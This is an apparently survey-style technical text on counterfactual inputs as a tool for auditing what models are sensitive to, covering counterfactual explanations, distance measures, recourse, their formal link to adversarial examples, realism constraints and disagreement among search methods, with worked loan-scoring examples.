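# Counterfactual inputs as evidence of what an AI model is sensitive to

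## What counterfactual inputs are and what overseers use them for

A counterfactual input is a changed copy of a real input to an AI model, run through the model to see whether the output changes. For example, a bank can rerun a refused loan application with a higher income, and an auditor can rerun a CV with a different name. The difference between the original and the copy is the edit. If the output changes, the model is sensitive to something in the edit. Overseers, meaning auditors, developers, regulators and anyone else who must judge a model's behaviour, can learn this without looking inside the model. They often have no way to look inside, and even when they do, a modern model's internal state consists of millions of interdependent numbers, and nobody can simply read a reason off them.

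Investigators can use counterfactual inputs in two different ways. They can choose an output and search for the smallest edit to the input that produces it, or they can choose the edit in advance, such as swapping one name for another, and record what the model does. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, distinguish between asking how to alter the data to get a given outcome and asking what the outcome would be if the data looked a certain way.

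Searching for an edit that changes the decision is useful to someone who wants a different one. Overseers more often suspect a particular factor already, so they know which edit to test. According to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), a legal explanation has to show whether a certain factor determined the outcome, and one way to find out is to change that factor, such as the person's race. With large language models the two uses can overlap, as in CHIVE, a 2026 pipeline from the AI developer Anthropic that looks for prompt edits that change a model's behaviour.

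### The smallest edit

Much of the work on searching for counterfactual inputs goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). Legal scholars were then disputing whether the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues thought it gave no binding right, but proposed counterfactual explanations as a kind that companies could offer anyway. A counterfactual explanation is a statement that a given small edit to the input would have changed the output. In their example, an applicant learns that an income of £30,000 led to the refusal of a loan and that £45,000 would have led to an offer.

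They wanted the explanation to help the person affected understand why the decision came out as it did, give that person grounds for contesting it, and show what to change to get a better result next time. In their view, none of this requires an account of the system's internal logic.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice read the law differently, ruling that the GDPR does give a right to an explanation. The case concerned an Austrian customer who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract of €10 a month. The court's view of what an explanation might contain was close to the 2017 proposal, however. It said a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the customer how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

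Wachter and colleagues turned the search into an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the candidate counterfactual, $f(x')$ the model's output on the candidate, and $y'$ the output wanted. The squared term penalizes missing the target, $d$ is the distance between the two inputs, and $\lambda$ sets how much a miss counts relative to that distance. The search changes $x'$ and keeps the model's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to fit the data. In practice one solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. Because such a search can get stuck, it was started from several random points and the best solution was kept. The other solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

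Everything then hangs on $d$. As a first choice they suggested

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$. To get it, one takes the median of that feature over a set of people, notes how far each person lies from the median, and takes the median of those gaps. Income varies by thousands and years in a job by ones, so some rescaling is unavoidable if the two are to go into one sum. Dividing by the MAD makes a change cheap in a feature that varies a lot anyway, and a few extreme cases hardly affect it.

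### A lender with two features

Suppose a lender approves an applicant if 0.1 × income (in thousands) + 0.5 × years employed is at least 4. An applicant with an income of 25 thousand and 1 year in the job scores 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.0 and is refused. The applicant needs one more point, which could come from 10 thousand more in income, two more years in the job, or a smaller increase in both.

Which of these is the smallest edit depends on the MADs, as the table shows for two sets of them.

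| Edit | Distance if the MADs are 10 (income) and 4 (years) | Distance if the MADs are 20 (income) and 2 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 more income | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 more years | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 more income and 1 more year | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With MADs of 10 for income and 4 for years, the search recommends that the applicant wait two years. With MADs of 20 and 2, it recommends earning more. The applicant and the rule are the same in both cases, and only the spread of other people's incomes and careers differs. The search recommends the income change whenever the MAD for income is more than five times the MAD for years. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object to this dependence on other people's data. One lender's data might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and a competitor's with $10,000,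 and neither figure need reflect how hard it is for the applicant to gain a year or a pay rise. They also note that most of the technical literature had by then settled on the MAD-weighted distance.

The example also shows why $\lambda$ has to rise. With the first pair of MADs and $\lambda$ = 1, the best trade-off is 1.5 more years, which brings the score to 3.75, still a refusal. At $\lambda$ = 25 the score reaches 3.99. The example also shows why the formula adds up absolute changes. The total distance for a mixed edit always falls between those for the two single-feature edits, so a mixed edit never beats both, and the search tends to alter few features. Squared distance on the raw numbers would instead give about 1.92 more years together with 0.38 more income, which is a more complicated recommendation for a person to follow.

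Wachter and colleagues found the same effect in real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average (GPA) and law school admission test (LSAT) score, then looked for the smallest change to each student's inputs that would make the prediction average. For one white student with a GPA of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3, the two distance measures gave different edits for the same network. Under raw squared distance, the nearest edit raised the GPA to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4, and the LSAT score to 20.6. Under the MAD-weighted distance, it left the GPA at 2.7 and raised the LSAT score to 34.9.

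### Terms for judging counterfactuals

A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's output as stated. For the applicant above, suggesting an income increase of eight is invalid because it yields only 3.8. For a group of people, *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) defines validity as the proportion for whom the suggested edit brings the favourable decision.

Proximity is how close the counterfactual lies to the original under the chosen distance, so it depends on any arbitrary choices in the scaling. Sparsity is how few features, or words, the edit changes. *NICE* (2021), which presents a search algorithm of the same name, treats sparsity as another measure of proximity, but repeats the criticism that it is a very rough one, because a pay rise of a hundred and a pay rise of a million both count as one changed feature.

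Realism is how closely the counterfactual resembles inputs that occur in practice; a GPA of 8.4, for example, is completely unrealistic. Papers usually call this "plausibility" and measure it in different ways. *counterfactuals* (2023), which describes a software package for the statistical language R, treats a counterfactual as plausible if it lies close to the data manifold, roughly the region where real cases fall. *Fair Recourse for All* uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary data, and treats an input as an outlier if the network rebuilds it badly.

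The need for realism is clearest with images, where pixel changes that a person can barely see may flip a classifier's label. Wachter and colleagues say these changes, known as adversarial perturbations, are counterfactuals by a different name, and suggest that they work because the altered image lies slightly outside the space of real images. Making an edit smaller can make it less realistic, and different search methods often return different valid edits for the same decision.

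The counterfactual simulatability of an explanation is how well it helps an observer predict the model's output on edited inputs. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, the reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives a case where such an expectation failed. OpenAI's GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca, and explained that people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it said no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to mispredict the model's second answer.

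Chen and colleagues split the idea into two measures. Precision is the share of edited inputs on which the reader's prediction matches the model's actual output, excluding those for which the explanation supports no prediction. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the edited inputs the explanation covers, so an explanation scores low if it covers only near copies of the original question. Because a predictor may guess correctly without the explanation, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has it guess the model's answer to a changed question before and after seeing the explanation, and credits the explanation with the improvement.

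Simulatability is related to faithfulness, which is whether an explanation agrees with the model's own decision process. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as the special case of faithfulness in which a human or a language model does the predicting. The two can still differ greatly. A printout of all the model's weights is perfectly faithful, as Chen and colleagues point out, but no reader could predict anything from it.

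### Recourse and oversight

A loan applicant may use a counterfactual to find out how to get the loan, while a regulator may use the same one to learn how the lender decides. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering input variables they can act on. Applicants can change their income but not their age, and they can earn a doctorate but not undo one. An edit that makes the applicant ten years younger may be valid, close and sparse, but the applicant can't use it as recourse.

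Even an edit to the right kind of feature may not correspond to anything a person can do. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which shift input features independently of one another, from consequential recommendations, which are actions with effects in the world. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a change of job. Suppose the applicant to the lender above is told to earn 10 more and moves to a better-paid job. The applicant now has an income of 35 but no years employed, so they score 3.5 and are refused again. If they instead stay a year and get a rise of 5, they score 4.0 and get the loan, with half the increase given in the explanation.

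Recourse may also need to take into account what the model is supposed to predict. In an example from *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022), a hospital screens visitors for Covid with a model that uses their symptoms. Cough drops would get an infected visitor past the model without curing the infection, so König and colleagues consider them bad advice. An overseer would still want to know about them, because they reveal what the model relies on.

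König and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestability, the possibility of challenging a decision as wrong by common sense, morality or law. An explanation for contesting a decision has to reflect the model's rationale, whereas advice on recourse must also respect constraints unrelated to the model, such as what the person can change. Overseers need the kind of explanation used for contesting, because they need to know what the output depends on, including features that nobody can change, which are often the ones that discrimination law protects.

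Advice on recourse can fail as oversight because it can leave out a feature that affected the decision. If the lender also takes off 1 point for anyone born in a certain district, an applicant from that district with an income of 35 and 1 year in the job scores 3.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 3.0. Raising income by 10 or time in the job by two years would be a valid and feasible edit. Neither edit mentions the district, although the lender would have approved the same person, born elsewhere, with a score of 4.0. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations that pick out the features easiest to change might conceal that a decision depended on race, and leave people believing that they had control over the outcome.

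The MAD formula can hide such a feature even when nobody has excluded it from the search. If fewer than half the applicants come from the district, the median deviation for that feature is zero, and dividing by zero makes any change to it count as infinitely large. An overseer who swaps the birthplace and resubmits the form finds the penalty at once.

### What a result proves

Some models always give the same output for the same input. If such a model refuses one application and approves a copy that differs only in birthplace, its output depends on birthplace at that input, because a rule that ignored birthplace would have given both the same answer. Counterfactual inputs are appealing as evidence mainly because this inference is short and needs no theory of how the model works.

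A changed output shows that the edit as a whole mattered, but not that every part of it did. For one black student in the law school data, the nearest edit under the MAD-weighted distance raised the LSAT score from 28 to 33.5 and changed the student's race to white. Wachter and colleagues say the change of race must have contributed, given the kind of distance they use, because a change that didn't help to reach the target would only add to the distance. An edit written by hand may include changes that have no effect. A new name on a CV, for example, may suggest a different sex, ethnicity and age all at once, and a changed output shows only that something about the name mattered.

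Many language models sample their responses, so they can give different answers to the same unedited prompt. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the edit caused the change. Overseers have to run the original and edited prompts repeatedly and compare how often each answer appears.

A counterfactual also proves something only about inputs similar to the one edited. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* says an explanation needs to hold only for related situations, so one about an elderly, frail patient need not apply to a young cancer patient. To learn whether a model treats a group badly in general, an overseer has to repeat the edit over many inputs. Wachter and colleagues concede that the best tools for uncovering systematic bias are probably large-scale statistical analyses, not explanations of individual decisions.

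Failing to find a counterfactual is much weaker evidence than finding one. For a single network trained on the law school data, the nearest edit in the published sample changed race for both black students but only the LSAT score for the three white students. Somebody who had seen only the white students' explanations might have concluded that the network ignored race. Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual that leaves a protected attribute unchanged is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant. A search for the closest edit finds only the dependence that takes the smallest change to exploit, and the model may have others.

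Testing a chosen edit can also miss a dependence. An applicant born in the penalised district, with an income of 20 and 1 year in the job, scores 1.5 and would score 2.5 if born elsewhere. The lender refuses both versions, so an overseer will notice the one-point penalty only if they can see the scores as well as the decisions.

The result of a counterfactual test also depends on which replacement value is used. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a toy classifier that decides where to take a friend. It picks the beach on hot days, the mountain on mild days if the friend likes climbing or on freezing days if she likes skiing, and the cinema otherwise. On a freezing day, it picks the cinema for a friend who likes reading. Changing reading to climbing doesn't alter that choice, so the activity seems not to matter, but changing reading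 to skiing switches the choice to the mountain.

Amgoud and Cooper use such cases to formally distinguish necessary reasons from sufficient ones. A necessary reason is a part of the input that, if replaced with any other values, changes the output. A sufficient reason is a particular set of new values that changes the output. They show that nearly all existing search methods return sufficient reasons for single cases, one of five types of counterfactual their axioms allow. An ordinary counterfactual explanation is therefore evidence that one particular replacement changes the output, but not evidence of what other replacements would do.

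A null result is strong evidence when the search provably covers every permitted action. Ustun and colleagues note that an action may exist even when a method fails to find one. For linear classifiers, they use an integer-programming solver that either returns the easiest action or proves that no permitted action works. In their experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) extends the idea to any type of model by listing every input the person could reach and querying the model on each. When a full list is impractical, the procedure can still confirm recourse if it finds an approved point, and otherwise it abstains.

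Such a certificate covers only the edits that were checked, and free text allows too many to check them all. Replacing two words of a hundred-word prompt, with a vocabulary of 50,000, allows more than 12 trillion edits. If an overseer tries a thousand of them on a language model and sees no change, the result applies only to those thousand.

Changing an input can show whether a model's output changes, but not how the model computes it. Wachter and colleagues say their explanations describe how a decision depends on external facts, and offer them as an alternative to explaining the system's internal logic. The lender could apply its rule as written, multiply everything by ten and compare the total with 40, or look up each combination in a long table. Every counterfactual input would give the same result whichever method the lender used.

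## Formal results on smallest changes and realistic changes

A search for the smallest edit can return a change that flips the output but means nothing to a person. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. A photograph's total falls 10 short of the threshold for a different label. The edit with the smallest squared distance brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds 0.001 to the total, so together they add the missing 10. The photograph would look the same to a viewer. With only 100 pixels and the same weights, each pixel would have to change from fully black to fully white or the reverse.

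If the new label is wrong, security researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. They had been computing such images since 2014, three years before Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, using much the same optimisation. An overseer whose search returns one learns that the label depends on this pattern of pixels, but cannot describe the pattern in words and has no reason to expect it in any other photograph.

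### Attacks and explanations from one formula

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when an attack and a counterfactual search return the same edit. They assumed that the model's score is linear near the input, $f(x)=w^\top x+b$, where $w$ holds the weights. They also put $\lambda$ on the distance, whereas the 2017 formula has it on the missed target. With squared distance and a target score $s$, the search of Wachter and colleagues then minimises $(f(x')-s)^2+\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$. The solution, after some simplification, is the edit

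$$\delta=\frac{s-f(x)}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

DeepFool, an attack that steps towards the nearest decision boundary, changes the input by $-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances keeping the edit small against changing the label, changes it by $c\,w$, where the attacker chooses $c$. Both attacks and the counterfactual search change each feature in proportion to its weight, and their edits differ only in length. The counterfactual search matches DeepFool if its target is the decision boundary ($s=0$) and the penalty on distance is weak enough for the search to reach it. The Carlini–Wagner attack matches both if $c$ gives an edit of that length.

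The result is exact for the lender that scores income and years employed, because its rule is linear. For the applicant who is one point short, DeepFool returns 0.38 thousand more in income and 1.92 more years employed, the same edit that squared distance gave before. Although DeepFool was designed to fool neural networks, this edit can also serve as loan advice, if overly precise.

For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues give an upper bound on how far apart the two results can lie:

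$$\lVert x_{\text{search}}-x_{\text{CW}}\rVert_p\le\left\lVert\frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I-\frac{ww^\top}{\lambda+\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\right)(s-f(x))-cI\right\rVert_p\lVert w\rVert_p$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $p$ selects the type of distance. The bound for DeepFool has the same form, with $-f(x)/\lVert w\rVert_2^2$ in place of $c$. The bound tightens as the original score approaches the target, but it can be very loose. For the lender, with $\lambda = 0.01$, the search and DeepFool return edits 0.07 apart, while the bound is about 49.

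They tested the bounds on data about income, bail and credit, with logistic regression and neural networks, and found no violations. This is weak evidence that the edits were similar, because the bounds can be very loose. For neural networks on the income and bail data, the search and the two attacks ordered the features almost identically by how they changed them, with average rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same order. This is good evidence that the algorithms agree on tables of data when every feature is free to change. The edits they agree on can still be meaningful, as the lender's was.

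### What makes an edit adversarial

Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons why adversarial images fail to explain decisions. Attack researchers used distances that spread the change over many pixels, and the altered images were not quite real. Browne and Swift (2020) reject both reasons in *Semantics and explanation*. Other researchers had fooled classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is the sparsest possible edit and still explains nothing. Altered images had also fooled classifiers after being printed and photographed, so they can exist in the world.

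Browne and Swift regard the two computations as formally equivalent but say they differ in what the features mean. A reader knows what income is and can object if a lender relies on race, but can't make sense of the redness of one pixel or object to its use. For an image classifier, they imagine an explanation that refers to the network's internal units, for example by saying that the label would have been "car" instead of "building" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They add that researchers had found units with such clear meanings only in favourable cases.

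Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same mathematical object. He imagines a classifier that gives the correct label to every input that has one. A search starting from a handwritten 3 could still find a similar-looking 9, which would be a counterfactual, but no adversarial example could exist because the classifier would never mislabel an input. He therefore defines a counterfactual to $x$ as an input at the minimum distance from $x$ among those with a different output, and an adversarial example as any input within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ whose output is both different and wrong.

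The definitions also differ in how far the edited input may be from the original, which Freiesleben considers the less important difference. An attack that changes the input slightly more than necessary still works, and may even work on more models, but an explanation that changes more than necessary can mislead. For example, if the edit also changes an applicant's sex from female to male, she will think that sex mattered even though the model ignores it.

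Freiesleben disputes the argument from meaning by citing researchers who attack models of tabular data by altering features that experts consider irrelevant, and others who produce apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images. The two accounts differ on one of his own examples, in which an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. Everybody knows what a pet is, so the edit is a good explanation by Browne and Swift's standard, and it reveals that the lender counts pets. It is adversarial by Freiesleben's standard if the approval is wrong, since her ability to repay has not changed.

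Both standards are useful to an overseer, who needs meaningful features to say what the output depends on and the true label to say whether the changed output is an error. The true label is often harder to get. Browne and Swift note that when a bank or a court uses a prediction to make the decision, there is no independent ground truth to compare it with, and Freiesleben accepts that some inputs have no true label. An auditor can therefore show that a lender takes applicants' pets into account without being able to show that any particular approval was a mistake.

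### How methods enforce realism

A simple way to keep an edit realistic is to copy values from a real case. *NICE* starts from the nearest training case that has the other label and that the model classifies correctly. It copies that case's values into the original input one feature at a time, choosing at each step the feature that moves the score furthest towards the other label, and stops when the output flips. The search always flips the output eventually, because copying every feature reproduces the real case. But if the output flips early, the result mixes values from two cases and may not resemble any real one.

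The algorithm can also skip the copying and return the real case whole. In tests on 40 datasets against six other methods, whole cases were among the most realistic counterfactuals, and the hybrids were the closest and sparsest. A version that also scores each hybrid with an autoencoder fell between whole cases and the other hybrids on closeness and sparsity.

Other methods estimate from the data how probable each input is, then reject or penalise improbable edits. In *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024) point out that two common density models, kernel density estimates and Gaussian mixtures, work poorly for categories such as occupation. Their method, LiCE, uses a sum-product network, which starts with a distribution for each feature, multiplies the distributions of features modelled as independent, and takes weighted averages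 of alternative distributions.

An integer-programming solver then searches for the closest edit that is likely enough. Because the solver requires linear constraints, Němeček and colleagues replace the logarithm of each weighted average with the logarithm of its largest term. This can only understate the likelihood, and the error for each weighted average is at most the logarithm of the number of terms. The mean error over the whole network was at most 0.53 on each of three datasets.

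Generative models enforce realism less directly. A variational autoencoder compresses an input into a few numbers. The search changes those numbers and decodes them into a new input, which tends to resemble the data. One such method, C-CHVAE, found valid counterfactuals for 85% of the cases that Němeček and colleagues drew from the Give Me Some Credit dataset, but for only 13% of those from a census dataset and 12% from a German credit dataset.

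Requiring changes to be realistic does not separate counterfactual explanations from adversarial attacks either. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that C-CHVAE and an attack called the natural adversarial example solve the same problem if both use the same generative model and the search may change every feature. The two methods' results differ by at most $L(r_1+r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances the two searches moved in the generative model's compressed representation and $L$ is the largest factor by which decoding can stretch a distance. In the neural-network tests, the edits from these two methods had average rank correlations of 0.98 and 1.00. The average correlations between a method that used a generative model and one that did not were lower, between 0.63 and 0.74.

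### Cost under one model and validity under others

Several models can be almost equally accurate on the same data and still disagree about individual people. A bank may have had no strong reason to choose the model it uses, and may replace it next year. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) asked what happens to a counterfactual calculated for the first model when another model replaces it. They compared the closest counterfactuals with counterfactuals required to lie where real data occur.

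For a single model, the closest realistic counterfactual can never be nearer to the applicant than the closest counterfactual overall, because the search has fewer points to choose from. It has also been argued that it is at most twice as far away. The argument uses two steps, first from the applicant to the closest counterfactual, then from there to the nearest realistic input. The applicant is also a realistic input, so the second step cannot be longer than the first, and the total is at most double the first step. This assumes a perfect generative model. It also assumes that the model being explained approves the input reached by the second step, which is not guaranteed, since that input could be the refused applicant.

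In their experiments, on Give Me Some Credit and on applications for home equity loans, they generated counterfactuals for one model and tried them on others whose error rates were within about five percentage points. These included models of the same type and of different types, such as a random forest in place of a linear model. Counterfactuals from a variational autoencoder transferred better than those from two closest-edit methods in almost every comparison. They did slightly worse when moving from random forests to linear models on the home equity data. The autoencoder's counterfactuals also required larger changes, measured by how far each feature moved through the ranking of the population. Their better transfer is an experimental result that no theorem in the paper implies.

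*NICE* reports figures for a similar comparison. Of the whole real cases it found for neural networks, 94.3% also had the desired label under a random forest trained on the same data, compared with 68.3% of the sparsest hybrids. When the cases were found for random forests and tested on neural networks, the figures were 80.9% and 64.4%. Some of this advantage comes from the method's design, because it accepts only real cases that the first model labels correctly, and any other accurate model will probably label them correctly too.

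An applicant benefits from an edit that works under many models, but an overseer of one particular model may learn more from an edit that fails under others, because it shows behaviour that equally accurate models don't share. One applicant in the data of Pawelczyk and colleagues had paid 30 to 59 days late three times and more than 90 days late four times. The autoencoder's edit removed all the late payments, which is sensible and would probably satisfy any lender. An integer-programming method for linear models reduced the payments 30 to 59 days late from three to two, but raised those 60 to 89 days late from none to two. Pawelczyk and colleagues rightly call this inconsistent as advice. But because the method looks for the smallest edit, the linear model must have counted extra late payments in the applicant's favour, a defect that the autoencoder's edit does not reveal.

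Later methods aim for edits that are both sparse and realistic. Tests of LiCE show that the difficulty of achieving both depends on the data. On Give Me Some Credit, Němeček and colleagues required each counterfactual to be at least as likely as the median training case. The solver found an answer within its two-minute limit for only 60% of applicants, compared with 100% without the requirement. The average distance rose from 5.9 to 11.0 and the average number of changed features from 2.1 to 4.4, although these averages cover different sets of applicants. On the German credit data, the same requirement hardly worsened the results. A version that rewards likelihood without requiring it always found an answer on Give Me Some Credit and kept the edits close, but they were much less likely.

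Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos (2026), in *FCx*, train a variational autoencoder with penalties for changing many features, for falling where data are sparse and for breaking causal rules, such as the rule that age cannot decrease. On US census data with nine features, 91% of its counterfactuals obeyed the age rule, compared with 8% for DiCE, a popular method that seeks varied counterfactuals, but they changed an average of 4.5 features, compared with 1.5 for DiCE. The evidence that its counterfactuals are realistic is weaker, because the outlier score, as the paper defines it, compares each counterfactual with other counterfactuals, so a tight cluster of unrealistic ones would pass.

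### Two credit scores that usually agree

Requiring changes to be realistic can also hide a dependence completely. Suppose a lender buys a score for each applicant from each of two credit agencies. Both scores have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because the agencies usually agree. The lender approves an applicant if the first score exceeds the second by at least 1, an odd rule that is easy to analyse. An applicant with scores (0, 0) is refused.

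The Mahalanobis distance measures an edit against the way the features vary together. For an edit that adds $a$ to the first score and $b$ to the second, it is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{a^2-1.8ab+b^2}{0.19}}$$

where 1.8 is twice the correlation and 0.19 is one minus its square. Raising both scores by 0.5 costs only 0.51, because scores that rise together are common. Raising the first by 0.5 and lowering the second by 0.5 costs 2.24, although the ordinary straight-line distance is the same. That second edit, which takes the applicant to (0.5, −0.5), is the closest counterfactual. The one-feature edit to (1, 0) also gets the loan, at a distance of 2.29.

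If an overseer treats everything beyond a distance of 2 as unrealistic, the search finds no counterfactual, and the overseer may conclude that this applicant's scores make no difference, when they are all the lender looks at. The guarantee of a realistic counterfactual at no more than twice the distance also fails, because the lender refuses everyone within the limit. A limit of 2.25 would allow the edit to both scores but still exclude the edit to only one.

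The limit also excludes inputs that real applicants have. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 13.5% of applicants lie beyond a distance of 2 from the average. About 1.3% of all applicants get the loan, and all of them are in the group excluded as unrealistic.

### True to the model or true to the data

Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a choice between explanations that are "true to the model" and explanations that are "true to the data". They associate sparse edits with the model and realistic edits with the data. People who want to be true to the model accept an unrealistic edit that flips the output, because it reveals what the model uses. Those who prefer to be true to the data object that a flip on an input that never occurs is weak evidence of how the model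 will behave in deployment.

One argument for putting the model's behaviour ahead of realism is that realistic edits can include features the model ignores. Albini and colleagues give a toy rule with six inputs, all set to 1. Their counterfactual sets the first five to 0, although the rule does not use the fifth and setting only the first to 0 would have changed the output. Yet a common measure of importance, which counts how often counterfactuals change each feature, gives all five the same weight.

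In real data, removing unnecessary changes from counterfactuals can greatly alter which features appear most important. In a test on three datasets about lending and income, the 100 nearest real cases with the other outcome were used as counterfactuals, and features were ranked by how often they differed from the original. Each counterfactual was then reduced to changes that were all needed to flip the outcome, and the features were ranked again. The average rank correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.03 to 0.77 across the datasets, so at worst they were practically unrelated. An overseer with a realistic counterfactual can make the same check by restoring the changed features to their original values, singly and in combination, and seeing whether the output reverts.

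The two credit scores show how the choice affects an audit. Suppose the overseer wants to know whether a lender uses the first agency's score, a practice that might be forbidden. Lender A uses the rule above. Lender B looks only at the second score and approves at 0.8 or more. The overseer raises the first score from 0 to 1, and can either leave the second alone or, for realism, move it to 0.9, the value expected when the first score is 1.

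| Applicant's scores | Distance from (0, 0) | Lender A (uses both scores) | Lender B (uses only the second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | refuses | refuses |
| (1, 0) | 2.29 | approves | refuses |
| (1, 0.9) | 1.00 | refuses | approves |

The realistic edit wrongly indicates that Lender A does not use the first score and that Lender B does. The unrealistic edit gives the right answer for both lenders. To find out whether a model uses a particular feature, an overseer should therefore change only that feature, even if the resulting input looks odd.

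The case for using realistic data is strongest when the question is how much a dependence matters in practice. Suppose the two agencies agreed even more closely, with a correlation of 0.99. Lender A's rule would be the same, and the edit to (1, 0) would still flip its decision. But fewer than one applicant in a trillion would have scores far enough apart to get the loan. The flip would be evidence about the rule, but it wouldn't show what happens to applicants. To learn that, an overseer has to run the model on naturally occurring inputs and count the outcomes. Realism also matters more in tests of AI agents, because an odd scenario may itself alter the behaviour under study.

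For security, the search should be restricted to inputs an attacker could submit, however rare they are among honest users, because attackers need not stay close to the data. The applicant with the invented pets had to consider only what the bank would check, and the printed images show that someone can produce an unnatural input in the physical world. A model's designers might also want to know about adversarial flips for another reason. Freiesleben reports a view, due to Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, that many of them exploit patterns that do predict the label but that people do not use. On that view, these flips show what the model learned from its data and are not just accidents of strange inputs.

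Recourse needs counterfactuals that are both realistic and feasible, because a person has to live with the result. Experiments with readers are needed to settle which kind of edit teaches people more about a model. For an audit, a hard limit on realism is usually a poor choice, because the search then reports no counterfactual when the one it would have found lies too far from the data. An overseer can instead search without the limit and record each result's distance from the data. In the example, the finding would be "approved at (0.5, −0.5), distance 2.24", and anyone who considers distances above 2 unrealistic could still apply that limit afterwards.

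## Comparisons of methods: different valid counterfactuals for one decision

Dozens of search methods can produce counterfactual explanations, and the choice of method affects which explanation a user gets. When researchers have run several methods on the same model and inputs, the methods have mostly returned different edits, although each edit changes the output as stated.

### Ten methods on forty datasets

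Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) made the largest of these comparisons in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets, drew 200 cases from each dataset, and explained both models' decisions with ten counterfactual methods, including four versions of NICE. They also used two non-counterfactual methods: SHAP, which scores each feature's contribution to the output, and Anchors, which finds a rule that keeps the output the same. In total, they generated 192,000 explanations.

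In one case from census data, the model predicted that a 26-year-old woman earned less than $50,000. Two versions of NICE changed only her capital gains, from 0 to 8,614. DiCE raised them to 28,533 and also changed her age to 50. Another method, SEDC, did not change capital gains but changed six other features, which produced a 39-year-old man whose family relationship was "wife". One method found no counterfactual. Together, the methods changed 13 of the 14 features, but no feature was changed in every edit.

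Brughmans and colleagues measured this in two ways. A case's feature exclusion is the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out, and its feature span is the share that at least one explanation includes. Across the ten counterfactual methods, exclusion averaged 99.6% for both types of model. Span averaged 62.1% for the random forests and 63.3% for the neural networks. Someone free to choose the method could therefore leave out almost any feature they picked, and could include most features they picked.

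The high exclusion figure is partly to be expected, because any sparse explanation leaves out most features. The sparsest version of NICE changed an average of 15.7% of the features for the random forests, so it alone left out 84.3%. A feature also counts as excluded if the model never uses it. Exclusion is measured one feature at a time, so the figure does not show that a single explanation could avoid both sex and marital status, for example. An average near 100% can also hide exceptions. On monk3, a dataset with six features, exclusion for the random forest was 96.6%, or about one unavoidable feature, included by every method, for every five cases.

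A different weakness of span is that it counts any change in a number, however small. Methods that return a whole real case change almost every numerical feature, since two people rarely have exactly the same values. Brughmans and colleagues found that span varied greatly between datasets. Their tables show a pattern by feature type, though they saw none when they checked the number of features and the models' accuracy. For the random forests, span exceeded 90% in nine of the ten datasets with only numerical features and never reached 60% in the 14 datasets with only categorical features. Some of the measured disagreement therefore comes from trivial differences in numbers.

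The comparisons between pairs of methods are more informative. For two methods A and B, Brughmans and colleagues calculated the share of the features in A's explanation that B's explanation lacks:

$$\text{disagreement}(A,B)=\frac{|E_A\setminus E_B|}{|E_A|}$$

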